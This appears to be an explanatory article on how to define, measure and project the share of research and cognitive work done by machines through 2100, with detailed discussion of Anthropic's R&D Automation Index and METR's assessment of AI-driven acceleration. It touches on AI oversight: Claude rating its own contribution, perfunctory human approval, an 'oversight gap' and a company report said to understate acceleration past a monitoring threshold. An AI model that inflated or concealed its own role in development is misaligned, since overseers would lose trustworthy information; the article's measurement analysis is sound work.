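# How much research and infrastructure work machines could do by 2100, and how to measure, project and judge it

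## What the share means and ways to count it

The machine share is the part of a defined body of work that machines do instead of people. For centuries, the work people handed to machines was mostly physical. Since the middle of the twentieth century, machines have also taken on calculation, record-keeping and the monitoring of equipment, and in the 2020s artificial intelligence (AI) has extended this to writing, programming and parts of scientific research. Projecting the share for 2100 means estimating how large it will be in scientific research, in the operation of infrastructure and in cognitive labour generally. The estimate matters for education, employment and research funding, and for how much influence people would keep over work they no longer do themselves.

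Nobody appears to have published a forecast of exactly this share for 2100. Forecasters have predicted related quantities, such as the year in which AI will outperform a human researcher, but anyone who wants to derive the share from those forecasts needs to define it first. "Machines do 80% of the research" can be true or false of the same laboratory, depending on whether research is counted in tasks, hours, money, results or decisions.

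### Research, infrastructure operation and cognitive labour

Governments already have an agreed definition of research, set out in the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, uses this handbook to collect figures on research spending and staff. The OECD defines research and experimental development (R&D) as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge", and includes devising new applications for existing knowledge. An activity qualifies only if it aims at new findings, starts from original ideas, has an uncertain outcome, follows a plan and a budget, and leads to results that others could reproduce. A special investigation of deaths to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment is R&D, but a routine autopsy to find a cause of death is medical care.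 Developing a new way to measure temperature also qualifies, unlike keeping daily temperature records.

The definition covers basic research, applied research and experimental development. For example, a chemist does basic research when studying a class of reactions under various conditions, applied research when tuning a reaction to yield a polymer with particular properties, and experimental development when scaling the process up from the laboratory.

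Much scientific work falls outside the definition of R&D. Flanagan, Ribeiro and Ferri point out in an essay for the OECD on AI and scientific productivity that many scientific workers do routine monitoring and testing, of air, water or food for instance, which is not research. Such routine work is also the easiest to hand to machines, so a forecaster who counts all of science will probably start from a higher machine share than one who counts only R&D.

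The creativity condition is more awkward, because the OECD holds that "a human input is inherent to creativity in R&D" and that every R&D project needs the contribution of a researcher. Read literally, this means that a project machines carried out alone would not be R&D, however much it added to knowledge, so the machine share could never reach 100%. The share could even fall as automation advanced, because each project that became fully automatic would drop out of the total, along with its machine work. For a projection to 2100, it seems best to keep the five conditions but drop the requirement of a human contributor, and to state this change openly, since official statistics may not adopt it.

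Infrastructure operation means running, monitoring and maintaining shared systems such as power grids, railways, telecom networks, water supply and data centres. It includes both information work, such as balancing a power grid from a control room, and physical work, such as replacing a damaged cable. Machines' share of control-room work is a poor guide to their share of repair work, so forecasters have to state which of the two they include in "infrastructure".

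Cognitive labour is work that produces information or decisions and needs no physical handling. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe cognitive tasks in almost the same way, as anything a remote worker with a computer could do. For an illustrative calculation, they assume that half of all payments to labour go to such work, which would make it a third of the US economy.

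The three categories overlap. Reading the literature is both research and cognitive labour, and the grid dispatcher's job is both infrastructure operation and cognitive labour. Pipetting is also research, but it involves physical handling. Adding the three categories together would count some work twice, so a single figure for all of them needs a rule for the overlap.

### Which machines count, and when a machine does the work

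"Machines" here includes far more than AI. A combine harvester replaced dozens of farm workers, and software replaced most typists and travel agents, without any AI in the present sense. To estimate how far this had gone, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list tasks for each sector of the US economy and label each one, decade by decade, as done by machines or not. The list was restricted to tasks that production needs and that a person could in principle do. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950. In recent years they did around half of the tasks in retail and more than 85% in computer and electronics manufacturing. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement heroic and the paper preliminary, and they rerun their main results with automation at half the measured pace. The figures give a rough order of magnitude.

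Even a rough figure shows that the share is already far above zero if it includes all machines. A forecast of 80% for 2100 would mean an enormous change if it referred to AI alone, but some industries would already have reached that level if it referred to all machines.

AI is hard to distinguish from older automation. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025) reproduces a definition in which an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This covers a model that has learned to predict electricity demand but not a payroll program that applies fixed rules. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, instead lists technologies, among them text mining and speech recognition. The OECD notes that such definitions keep changing, so today's are unlikely to last until 2100. Also, when AI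 replaces an older machine, AI's share rises but people's share does not change. A long-range forecast is therefore safer if it counts all machines and reports AI as part of the total.

We should also separate what machines could do (capability) from what people use them for (adoption). In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) examine this difference in AI research, the field where automation has been measured most. Most of the data there come from benchmarks, standard sets of test problems. Real research has vaguer aims and longer timescales, and requires coordination across projects. Chan and colleagues conclude that rising scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is. Organisations may also decline to use a capable system because of its cost, or because nobody has authorised it to act.

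The share also depends on whether assistance counts as automation. Assistance means that a person does the task with a machine's help, while automation means that the machine does it, whether or not a person checks the result. Chan and colleagues describe the whole range in research, from a scientist who uses AI to suggest hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage. Statistics on use often don't separate the two. In a 2025 survey that Chan and colleagues cite, 47% of software developers used AI tools every day, but this figure doesn't distinguish tasks the tools did from tasks they only helped with. If a forecaster counts every assisted task as done by a machine, the share can approach 100% while people still do most of the work.

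### Five units

Counting tasks is the most direct method. The analyst lists every task in the work and marks each as done by a machine or a person. This requires no data on prices or time, and it works equally well for 1950, the present and an imagined 2100. But the result depends on how the work is divided into tasks. Splitting "analyse the data" into ten steps that machines do, while leaving "choose the question" as a single item, raises the machine share even though nothing in the laboratory has changed. A simple count also ignores how important each task is. Jones and Tonetti weight all tasks equally, which is correct within their model because the model accounts for importance elsewhere. A reader who uses the percentage outside the model loses that correction.

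Hours are closer to what people observe at work. Chan and colleagues propose software that classifies what is on researchers' screens and reports how much of their time goes to writing code, designing experiments, directing AI tools or reviewing what the tools produce. A shift from research itself towards directing and reviewing would be strong evidence of automation. However, the software would miss a researcher thinking on the way home, and time can also shift because a company has changed its priorities. Measuring the machine share in hours has a worse problem, because faster machines log fewer hours and so appear to do less. One remedy is to credit the machine with the hours that a person would have needed. This works for tasks that people used to do, but not for tasks that nobody would ever have done by hand. For example, if a person would need one minute per compound, a program that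 screens a billion chemical compounds would be credited with more than 8,000 working years, far outweighing everything else in the count.

One advantage of measuring the share by spending is that accountants already record it. Chan and colleagues define a capital share for AI research as the cost of computing for R&D divided by all R&D spending, including wages. This share should rise as machines take over from staff. But it also rises when a company trains a larger model or chips become more expensive, even if the division of work stays the same, and it can fall when machines become cheap. Something similar has happened with computers in general. According to Jones and Tonetti, their share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. Using that share to track how much work computers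 did would have wrongly suggested a decline.

Money spent on machines also pays people earlier in the supply chain, in chip factories and power stations. Chan and colleagues mention a broader version of the capital share that accounts for this by measuring how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. That is a much more demanding standard than having no people working in the laboratory.

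Most people who ask how much science machines will do have output in mind, but output is the hardest unit to pin down, partly because many products are made by both humans and machines. Flanagan and colleagues observe that debates about scientific productivity switch between the number of papers, the rate of important discoveries and the number of successful innovations. A machine share could be high on one of these and low on another. Volume is easy to count but also to inflate. Alphabet, Google's parent company, put AI's share of Google's new code at 50% in early 2026, but that figure doesn't show whether the code was good or worth writing. Chan and colleagues therefore propose that companies record the defects in AI-generated work, with their severity and the date of discovery. They concede that this is simpler for code than for scientific papers, where experts disagree about what counts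 as a defect and may find it only years after publication.

Counting who makes the final decisions comes closest to measuring who is in charge. Chan and colleagues suggest a survey at each major decision in an AI company, such as the launch of a large training run. Staff would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the documents or made recommendations that people adopted with little change. This would reveal influence that a record of who signed off would miss. But the answers are subjective, and researchers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations. A company could also publish the list of actions that its AI systems may take without approval, though the list would describe policy rather than practice. Where human approval has become perfunctory, people would be recorded as making every final decision even though they may make very few in substance.

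### One project counted five ways

Suppose a research project consists of 100 tasks, each of which takes a person one hour and costs $100. Without AI, the project takes 100 hours and costs $10,000. Now suppose an AI system does 90 of the tasks, 100 times faster than a person and for $5 each. People do the remaining 10 and approve everything. For simplicity, the tasks are done one after another and approval takes no time.

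The AI system finishes its tasks in 0.9 hours for $450, and people finish theirs in 10 hours for $1,000. The whole project takes 10.9 hours and costs $1,450.

| Unit | Calculation | Machine share |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Elapsed working time | 0.9 of 10.9 hours | about 8% |
| Spending | $450 of $1,450 | 31% |
| Output | depends on the comparison | no single value |
| Final decisions | 0 of 100 | 0% |

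The AI system's share of output has no single value because the project needs all of its tasks. In the time people alone would need to finish one project, the mixed team finishes 9.2, so one could credit the AI system with the extra 8.2, or 89% of the total. But without the people nothing gets finished, so one could also credit them with all of it. The two shares add up to 189%, and the example gives no accounting rule for choosing between them.

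The factor of 9.2 follows from Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who used the reasoning behind it in 1967 to argue that extra processors could speed up a program only so far. Let the original job take one unit of time. A fraction f of that time goes to work that a machine can speed up by a factor s, and the rest, 1 − f, stays as it was. The accelerated part now takes f/s, so the new total is (1 − f) + f/s. Speed-up is old time divided by new time:

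speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f = 0.9 and s = 100, this gives 1 / (0.1 + 0.009) = 1 / 0.109, or about 9.2. An infinitely fast machine would reduce f/s to zero but raise the result only to 10, because the ten human hours remain. f is a fraction of the original time, and it equals the share of tasks here only because every task takes an hour.

The last few tasks to be automated matter disproportionately. If the AI system did 99 of the tasks, the work would go about 50 times faster, and if it did all 100, the work would go 100 times faster. Automating the last task would add only one percentage point to the share of tasks but roughly double the pace. Chan and colleagues warn that a single activity that still depends on people, such as setting the overall direction, could similarly hold back AI research that machines otherwise run. Automating that activity could then speed up progress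 dramatically while barely changing the statistics. Economists capture a related effect with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily more of one kind of task can make up for less of another.

Small changes to the assumptions change some of the shares a lot. Approval always takes some time. If a person spends six minutes checking each of the AI system's 90 tasks, that adds nine hours, the speed-up drops from 9.2 to about 5, and AI's share of the spending falls from 31% to 19%, while its share of tasks stays at 90%. If approval takes no time but the price of an AI task falls from $5 to 50 cents, AI's share of the spending falls from 31% to about 4%, though the AI system does the same work. A forecaster who extrapolated the spending share while prices were falling would wrongly project a decline in AI's role.

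### The tasks of 2100

The example assumes that the 100 tasks stay the same, but they will change over 75 years. Flanagan and colleagues describe how computers replaced statistical analysis by hand, and how automated gene sequencing created a demand for new skills and eventually a new discipline, bioinformatics. A forecaster listing a biologist's tasks in 1950 would have included hand calculation but could not have included bioinformatics. Machines would by now do a large share of the tasks on that list.

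Automation itself often creates new tasks. Flanagan and colleagues describe a synthetic biology study in which robots and data analysis, brought in to do repetitive work such as pipetting, increased the number and variety of tasks that machines could not do. People had to prepare and supervise the robots, and check and standardise much more data. Chan and colleagues expect something similar in AI research, where people's work could shift towards checking that experiments were designed and run correctly.

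Jones and Tonetti still keep their list of tasks fixed. They define tasks so broadly that each has always existed, and treat new technology as a new way to do an old task. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that "repair the computer" fits this scheme less well. They tried a version with new products and new tasks, but it made the model much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions. A fixed list is therefore reasonable for a study of economic growth, but it leaves out too much for a forecast of who does the work, because people may end up doing work that does not yet exist.

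Suppose, for illustration, that in 2100 machines do 95 of today's 100 tasks, and that 100 new tasks have appeared, of which machines do 40 and people do 60. The machine share is 95% on today's list, but 135 out of 200, or about 68%, on a list that includes the new tasks. The gap depends on who does the new tasks. If machines did 99 of them, their share of the longer list would be 97%, slightly above their share of today's list. In the cases that Flanagan and colleagues describe, past automation created new work for people. Whether that will continue once machines can learn new tasks as fast as people do is an open question, and a fixed list leaves it out.

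Fixing the list of tasks makes a forecast precise enough to check, but it also raises the machines' share, because machines can take over more of the listed tasks while any new work people move into isn't counted. It is sensible to give two figures, one for today's tasks and one for whatever the work consists of in 2100, and to state that the second is more uncertain. Research poses a related problem because the OECD excludes routine work from R&D. A laboratory technique that becomes standard, and that machines then take over, may no longer count as R&D.

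### What people have forecast instead

The closest published forecasts either stop before 2100 or predict something other than the machine share. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has projected AI's capabilities and their effects on scientific R&D, but only to 2030. In surveys, AI researchers estimate when machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people, which is a forecast of capability. Economists simulate how automation would affect growth, and the share of automated tasks is one part of their models.

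Other forecasts concern single events. The question *When will an AI-written paper first get published*, on the public forecasting site Metaculus, covers the 50 top-ranked scientific journals. In January 2025 its median answer was June 2029, from just 22 forecasters. One such paper would be a milestone but would barely change the machine share of research. Another question, *When will AI be better than humans at AI research?*, is on a small play-money market. In November 2025 its traders gave a 91% probability that before 2100 an AI system would be better at AI research than the average human researcher working without AI. That is weak evidence, since play money gives traders little reason to think hard about an outcome that may be decades away. The figure is also only the chance that machines will be able to do one kind of research. The share they actually do could still be almost anything,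 depending on what people choose to hand over.

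## Measuring how much AI development is done by AI

AI development is a small part of science, but companies and outside researchers have measured automation there more closely than in any other field. In 2026, Epoch AI listed the tasks that make up AI research, and the AI company Anthropic used Epoch AI's rating scale to estimate how much of its own research its Claude models do. An independent group then spent eleven weeks examining how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and whether AI was the cause. Forecasters could use the same procedure in other fields by listing the tasks, rating how much of each one machines do, weighting the tasks and checking the ratings. The results matter outside AI companies because AI that speeds up its own development would probably take over other work sooner.

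### Listing and rating the tasks

Economists who study automation in the United States usually start from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains why this database is too coarse for AI research. The closest occupation, computer and information research scientist, has 15 tasks, and the first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Almost everything an AI engineer does fits that description, so a single rating for that task would mean little.

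Epoch AI therefore compiled its own list of more than sixty tasks from earlier studies and brainstorming, and sorted them into six categories that follow the research cycle. Work in the "Run" category, for example, might start with a benchmark and its supporting software and end with a set of results. Its subcategories are monitoring training runs and rescuing those that go wrong, maintaining large computer clusters, and keeping the service that answers users' requests stable.

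The way analysts divide the work changes the count, so Epoch AI made it a rule to split a task whenever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It also divided the work more finely where research needs judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training method, because people disagree about how well AI can do this. The rule makes each rating easier to interpret, since one number doesn't have to cover both easy and hard parts of a task. But a simple count then gives extra weight to the work Epoch AI divided most finely.

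Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5. Anthropic's index calls these automation levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1 (marginal) | Helps occasionally, for instance by looking something up | Work as before |
| AL2 (assists) | Speeds up parts of the task noticeably | Do most of the work and review everything |
| AL3 (collaborates) | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
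| AL4 (leads) | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5 (autonomous) | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

AL1 and AL2 are clearly assistance, and AL4 and AL5 are automation. AL3 is harder to classify because the AI system may do most of the labour, but the task would fail without the person directing it.

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and invites others to improve them, for example by surveying researchers about each task or by sorting records of AI use into the same categories. It also warns that the list reflects how people do research. Some tasks, such as writing memos to summarise findings, may disappear if AI systems can pass information to each other directly. AI might also eventually make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and a machine share calculated from today's list would leave out that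 work.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, describes how the company built it. Anthropic sampled its internal records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and extracted about 15,000 research and development tasks. It grouped these into a hierarchy of 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how Anthropic's staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned each kind an automation level.

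Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says AL5 would require an AI system to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without any human involvement.

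The same data therefore give a machine share of zero if only fully autonomous work counts, 26% if AI may work under supervision, and over 90% if close collaboration counts too. Some press coverage blurred these distinctions. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that Claude drives more than a quarter of the research, which leaves out the person who supervises and approves it. The 26% figure seems the most defensible for projecting who does the work, provided the forecaster mentions the supervision.

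The percentage also depends on how the kinds of task are weighted. Suppose AI led 98 of the 378 kinds. Counting every kind equally would give 26%. If those 98 kinds were small, frequent jobs that made up half of all tasks, weighting by frequency would give 50%. If the same jobs had taken up only a tenth of researchers' hours before AI, weighting by hours would give 10%. All three figures are correct, but only the last measures how much human effort AI has replaced.

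The share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but it may have risen much faster than Claude's actual contribution. A task moves from AL3 to AL4 when the person stops directing each step and starts supervising. If many kinds of task were just below that line in February, a modest improvement in Claude, or in the staff's willingness to trust it, could have moved many of them to AL4 at once. The records are another possible source of error because they capture only the work that people and AI agents write down.

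Anthropic also relied on Claude to rate Claude's own part in the work. It could check those ratings by asking staff to rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's answers, then comparing the staff's ratings with the model's and with one another. Where experienced researchers disagree about a task, there is no settled answer to compare with the model's. Agreement between staff and the model would be reassuring but wouldn't rule out a shared bias, since people who use Claude all day may misjudge its contribution in the same direction as the model does. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor its key measurements, according to Raj, and their ratings would be more convincing than the company's own.

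### AI-written code and research speed

AI companies more often publish a simpler number, the share of their code that AI writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's figure, and Alphabet's figure for new code at Google was 50% in early 2026. Both are much higher than the 26% of research that Claude leads, and they measure something narrower.

Writing code is only one activity in AI research. Chan and colleagues divide research into generating and choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results, and they place coding mainly in the design stage. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code, and AI now writes 80% of it instantly. This removes 40% of the original research time, so by Amdahl's law research goes about 1.7 times as fast (1 / 0.6). If people then spend a quarter of the time they saved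 on checking the AI system's code, the speed-up falls to about 1.4 times (1 / 0.7).

The Next Web reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produces more code, and that the company regards this as a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The same limit would apply in an Anthropic scenario, described by The Decoder, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more while people still set the direction.

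A high AI share of the code doesn't have to mean that people write less of it, because the total amount can grow. Thomas Kwa, a researcher who examined what the code figures imply about productivity, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the shared version that everyone uses in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If this figure and the 80% share refer to the same code, people still write a fifth of eight times the old amount, or 1.6 times as much as before.

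Kwa asks what the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic implies about the rest of the work. Suppose that researchers spent half their time on things other than coding, that AI hasn't sped those things up, and that every piece of code needs a fixed amount of them. Then even infinitely fast coding would let researchers at most double their output, by moving all their time to the other half of the job. They would also produce at most twice as much code, because any more would be useless without the matching ideas and analysis. Anthropic's contributors produced eight times as much, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The increase alone doesn't show whether researchers have become eight times as productive or most of the extra code is worthless.

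An eightfold increase in code is compatible with almost any speed-up in research, from none to eightfold. If AI has also sped up the work around the code, output could have risen by as much as a factor of eight. But much of the extra code may contribute little, so that research has hardly accelerated. Code may also partly replace other work. For example, a researcher who can easily run ten experiments puts less effort into deciding which one is best. A rough model of this last case treats research output as the square root of the product of code and other work, a standard form in which each can partly make up for the other. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa presents his own modelling assumptions and conclusion as a personal opinion, and notes that others at the evaluation group METR disagree.

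The direct way to settle this is to measure whether better models arrive faster.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts such a measurement. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. It published the assessment on 5 November, after working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free AI usage for the work.

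The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of what its staff could see. They had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and data on computing power, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and the efficiency of training methods. They also held about fifteen interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

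The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as further down, Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year.

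Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it also covers doubts about the index and the comparison period.

The estimate depends on which models it includes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference between METR's 1.9 and Anthropic's slightly earlier 1.7 to these models. thezvi concedes that with only the public models, one could still argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace.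 Bot Mutiny adds that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The estimated acceleration could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and METR thinks it may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But some growth rates had risen further shortly before the assessment ended, and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. The evidence favours a real acceleration, but it doesn't establish that the factor is two.

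#### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain. It reached the figure largely by ruling out other causes. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's view that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR accepted that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

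Before the assessment appeared, Todd considered a similar list in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and came to a different view. Todd thought it more plausible that Anthropic had brought future gains forward, for example by building a much larger model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large, and model size could not keep growing at that rate. METR's internal compute data count against this explanation for the acceleration up to October 2026, but outsiders cannot examine them.

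Staff reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains don't translate directly into gains for the company. An earlier review by METR (2026), published in May, criticised a staff survey at Anthropic for its sample size and for the framing and lack of detail of its questions, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

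The figures of 12 and 2 may be compatible. A programmer may finish a piece of code 12 times faster but still have to wait for a training run or a colleague's approval. People may also judge their productivity by the tasks they now hand to AI, many of which they would never have attempted without it. METR's interviewees said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and had so far made few fully autonomous contributions. This fits Anthropic's index, in which most of the work is at AL3.

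#### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment, and METR states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, and it reported that they did. It acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

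ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the response of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks. That analysis would add little unless it included the withheld figures.

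Anthropic's earlier statements give outsiders a reason to want the details. In August, the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version of the same report the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that it had already passed that level. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. A doubling matters because Anthropic uses it as a warning threshold, at which it plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place.

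METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but that the models may plausibly have crossed the threshold already. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is trivial and well within the measurement's uncertainty. It mainly shows how much can depend on a precise threshold for a quantity that is known only roughly.

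METR's result is slightly more credible because its team did not expect it. The team had thought that diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power would prevent a large acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Sceptics who change their minds after seeing the data are more persuasive than observers who find what they expected, even if the data remain secret.

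### Why a speed-up is not a machine share

METR's finding is the best available evidence of how much AI has accelerated AI development, but it doesn't measure what share of the work AI does. If progress were exactly twice as fast as before and AI had caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier rate. Amdahl's law can convert that speedup into a share of the work only if we know how much faster AI makes each task it is used for.

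| How much faster AI makes the tasks it affects | Share of the original work affected |
|---|---|
| Infinitely fast | 44% |
| 4 times | 59% |
| 2 times | 89% |
| 1.8 times | 100% |

In the first row, AI has fully taken over 44% of the work, while in the last row it helps with every task but may do none by itself. Both rows give the same speed-up, so we could not distinguish the two cases even with a perfect measurement of the pace.

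The calculation also treats faster progress as if it were faster research, but part of the progress in AI comes from using more computing power. If computing power contributed half of the old pace and kept growing at the same rate, research would have to contribute three times as much as before to double the total (0.5 from computing and 1.5 from research, instead of 0.5 from each). Each further improvement also takes more research than the last. AI's effect on research could therefore be considerably larger than its effect on the models' scores.

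METR compared the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, when researchers were already using AI. The earlier pace includes whatever AI contributed then, so the factor of two measures only what has been added since.

AI's share of the work can also rise without any speed-up. If a company uses AI to replace staff and keeps its output constant, AI might do 90% of the tasks while models improve no faster than before. A forecaster who read METR's figure as a share would miss this. They might also take a doubling of speed to mean that AI does half the work, which is correct only if AI does its half instantly and nothing else changes. Several forecasters have extrapolated METR's finding, but they project the pace of progress, which has to be converted to estimate AI's share of the work.

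### Evidence from outside Anthropic

No other laboratory appears to have published an index like Anthropic's. OpenAI has described its progress through milestones. In a September 2026 post called *Research acceleration*, it said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance the field.

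A milestone of this kind specifies the length and type of task that AI can manage, but not how often OpenAI's staff hand over such tasks or how much of the company's research consists of them. On Epoch AI's scale, an AI intern that needs a well-defined assignment and a supervisor would at best reach AL4 on some tasks. It would not help decide which tasks to assign.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on less well-defined assignments. It gave them research questions from unpublished papers, so that they could not have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering, yet the original authors rejected the results of both case studies. The machine share was therefore 100% if measured by engineering tasks, but zero if measured by acceptable research results. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may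 judge a rival attempt at their own question strictly. But the test assesses whether the finished work is any good, which is the part of research that task lists and code counts measure worst.

### Further measures of the extent of automation

Each of these figures comes from a different kind of measurement, and none can substitute for the others. Chan and colleagues propose several measures for companies to collect together. Some concern progress or the oversight gap, which is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The following concern the extent of automation.

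| Measure | What it would record |
|---|---|
| AI R&D evaluations | How well AI performs on research tasks under test conditions |
| Randomised trials | How people and AI compare on research work |
| Staff surveys | How much more productive researchers think AI makes them |
| Use in major decisions | How far AI shapes high-stakes choices |
| Researchers' time | How people divide their hours between research, directing AI and reviewing its output |
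| Headcount | How many researchers the company employs |
| Distribution of compute | How the company divides its computing power between uses |
| Capital share | How much of R&D spending goes to computing instead of staff |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without approval |

The first two measures show what AI could do, and the rest give signs of what it does in practice. Companies can most easily track headcount, compute and the capital share, because they already hold the records. Tracking researchers' time takes more effort but would add the most to Anthropic's index. If Claude leads a quarter of the work, researchers should be spending fewer hours on those tasks and more on supervision. If the index rose while their working days stayed the same, that would suggest that the ratings were too generous, or that AI was adding new work without replacing the old.

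Anthropic has published part of the compute measure. Raj reports that in one week of July 2026, safety research used about 6% of the computing power the company spent on AI R&D, and about 12% of the portion spent on R&D that AI itself carried out. The company cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power. These figures show what kind of research AI is working on. A single figure for AI's share of the work would not show this, because AI could do the same percentage of the work in two laboratories and advance very different kinds of research.

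Outsiders can estimate some of these quantities from public sources, especially headcount and the distribution of compute. For the rest, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and, where appropriate, publish industry totals. Confidential reporting would ease the conflict between METR and Anthropic over redactions, since officials could examine the evidence without exposing it to competitors. Industry totals would also show whether Anthropic is typical, which matters because the most detailed estimate so far of AI's share in AI research covers only six months at Anthropic and uses the company's own model as the judge.

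## Measuring the share in science and office work

No other field appears to have an equivalent of Anthropic's index. To estimate the machine share in the rest of science, forecasters must combine evidence about individual stages of research with counts of papers, laboratory output and results that companies credit to their AI systems. The data on office work are better, because several teams have given AI systems realistic assignments and asked experienced workers to grade the results.

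### What machines do at each stage of research

A research project usually involves choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it, analysing the data, writing up the findings and getting others to review them. Machines do much more of the work at some of these stages than at others.

People still seem to choose most of the questions. When Anthropic's biologists used Claude to look for unknown enzymes in 2026, they asked it for "interesting new examples" of one family, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. AI agents then picked the target. Mathematics may be an exception. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they seemed too specific or too contrary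 to expert opinion for anyone at the company to have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports.

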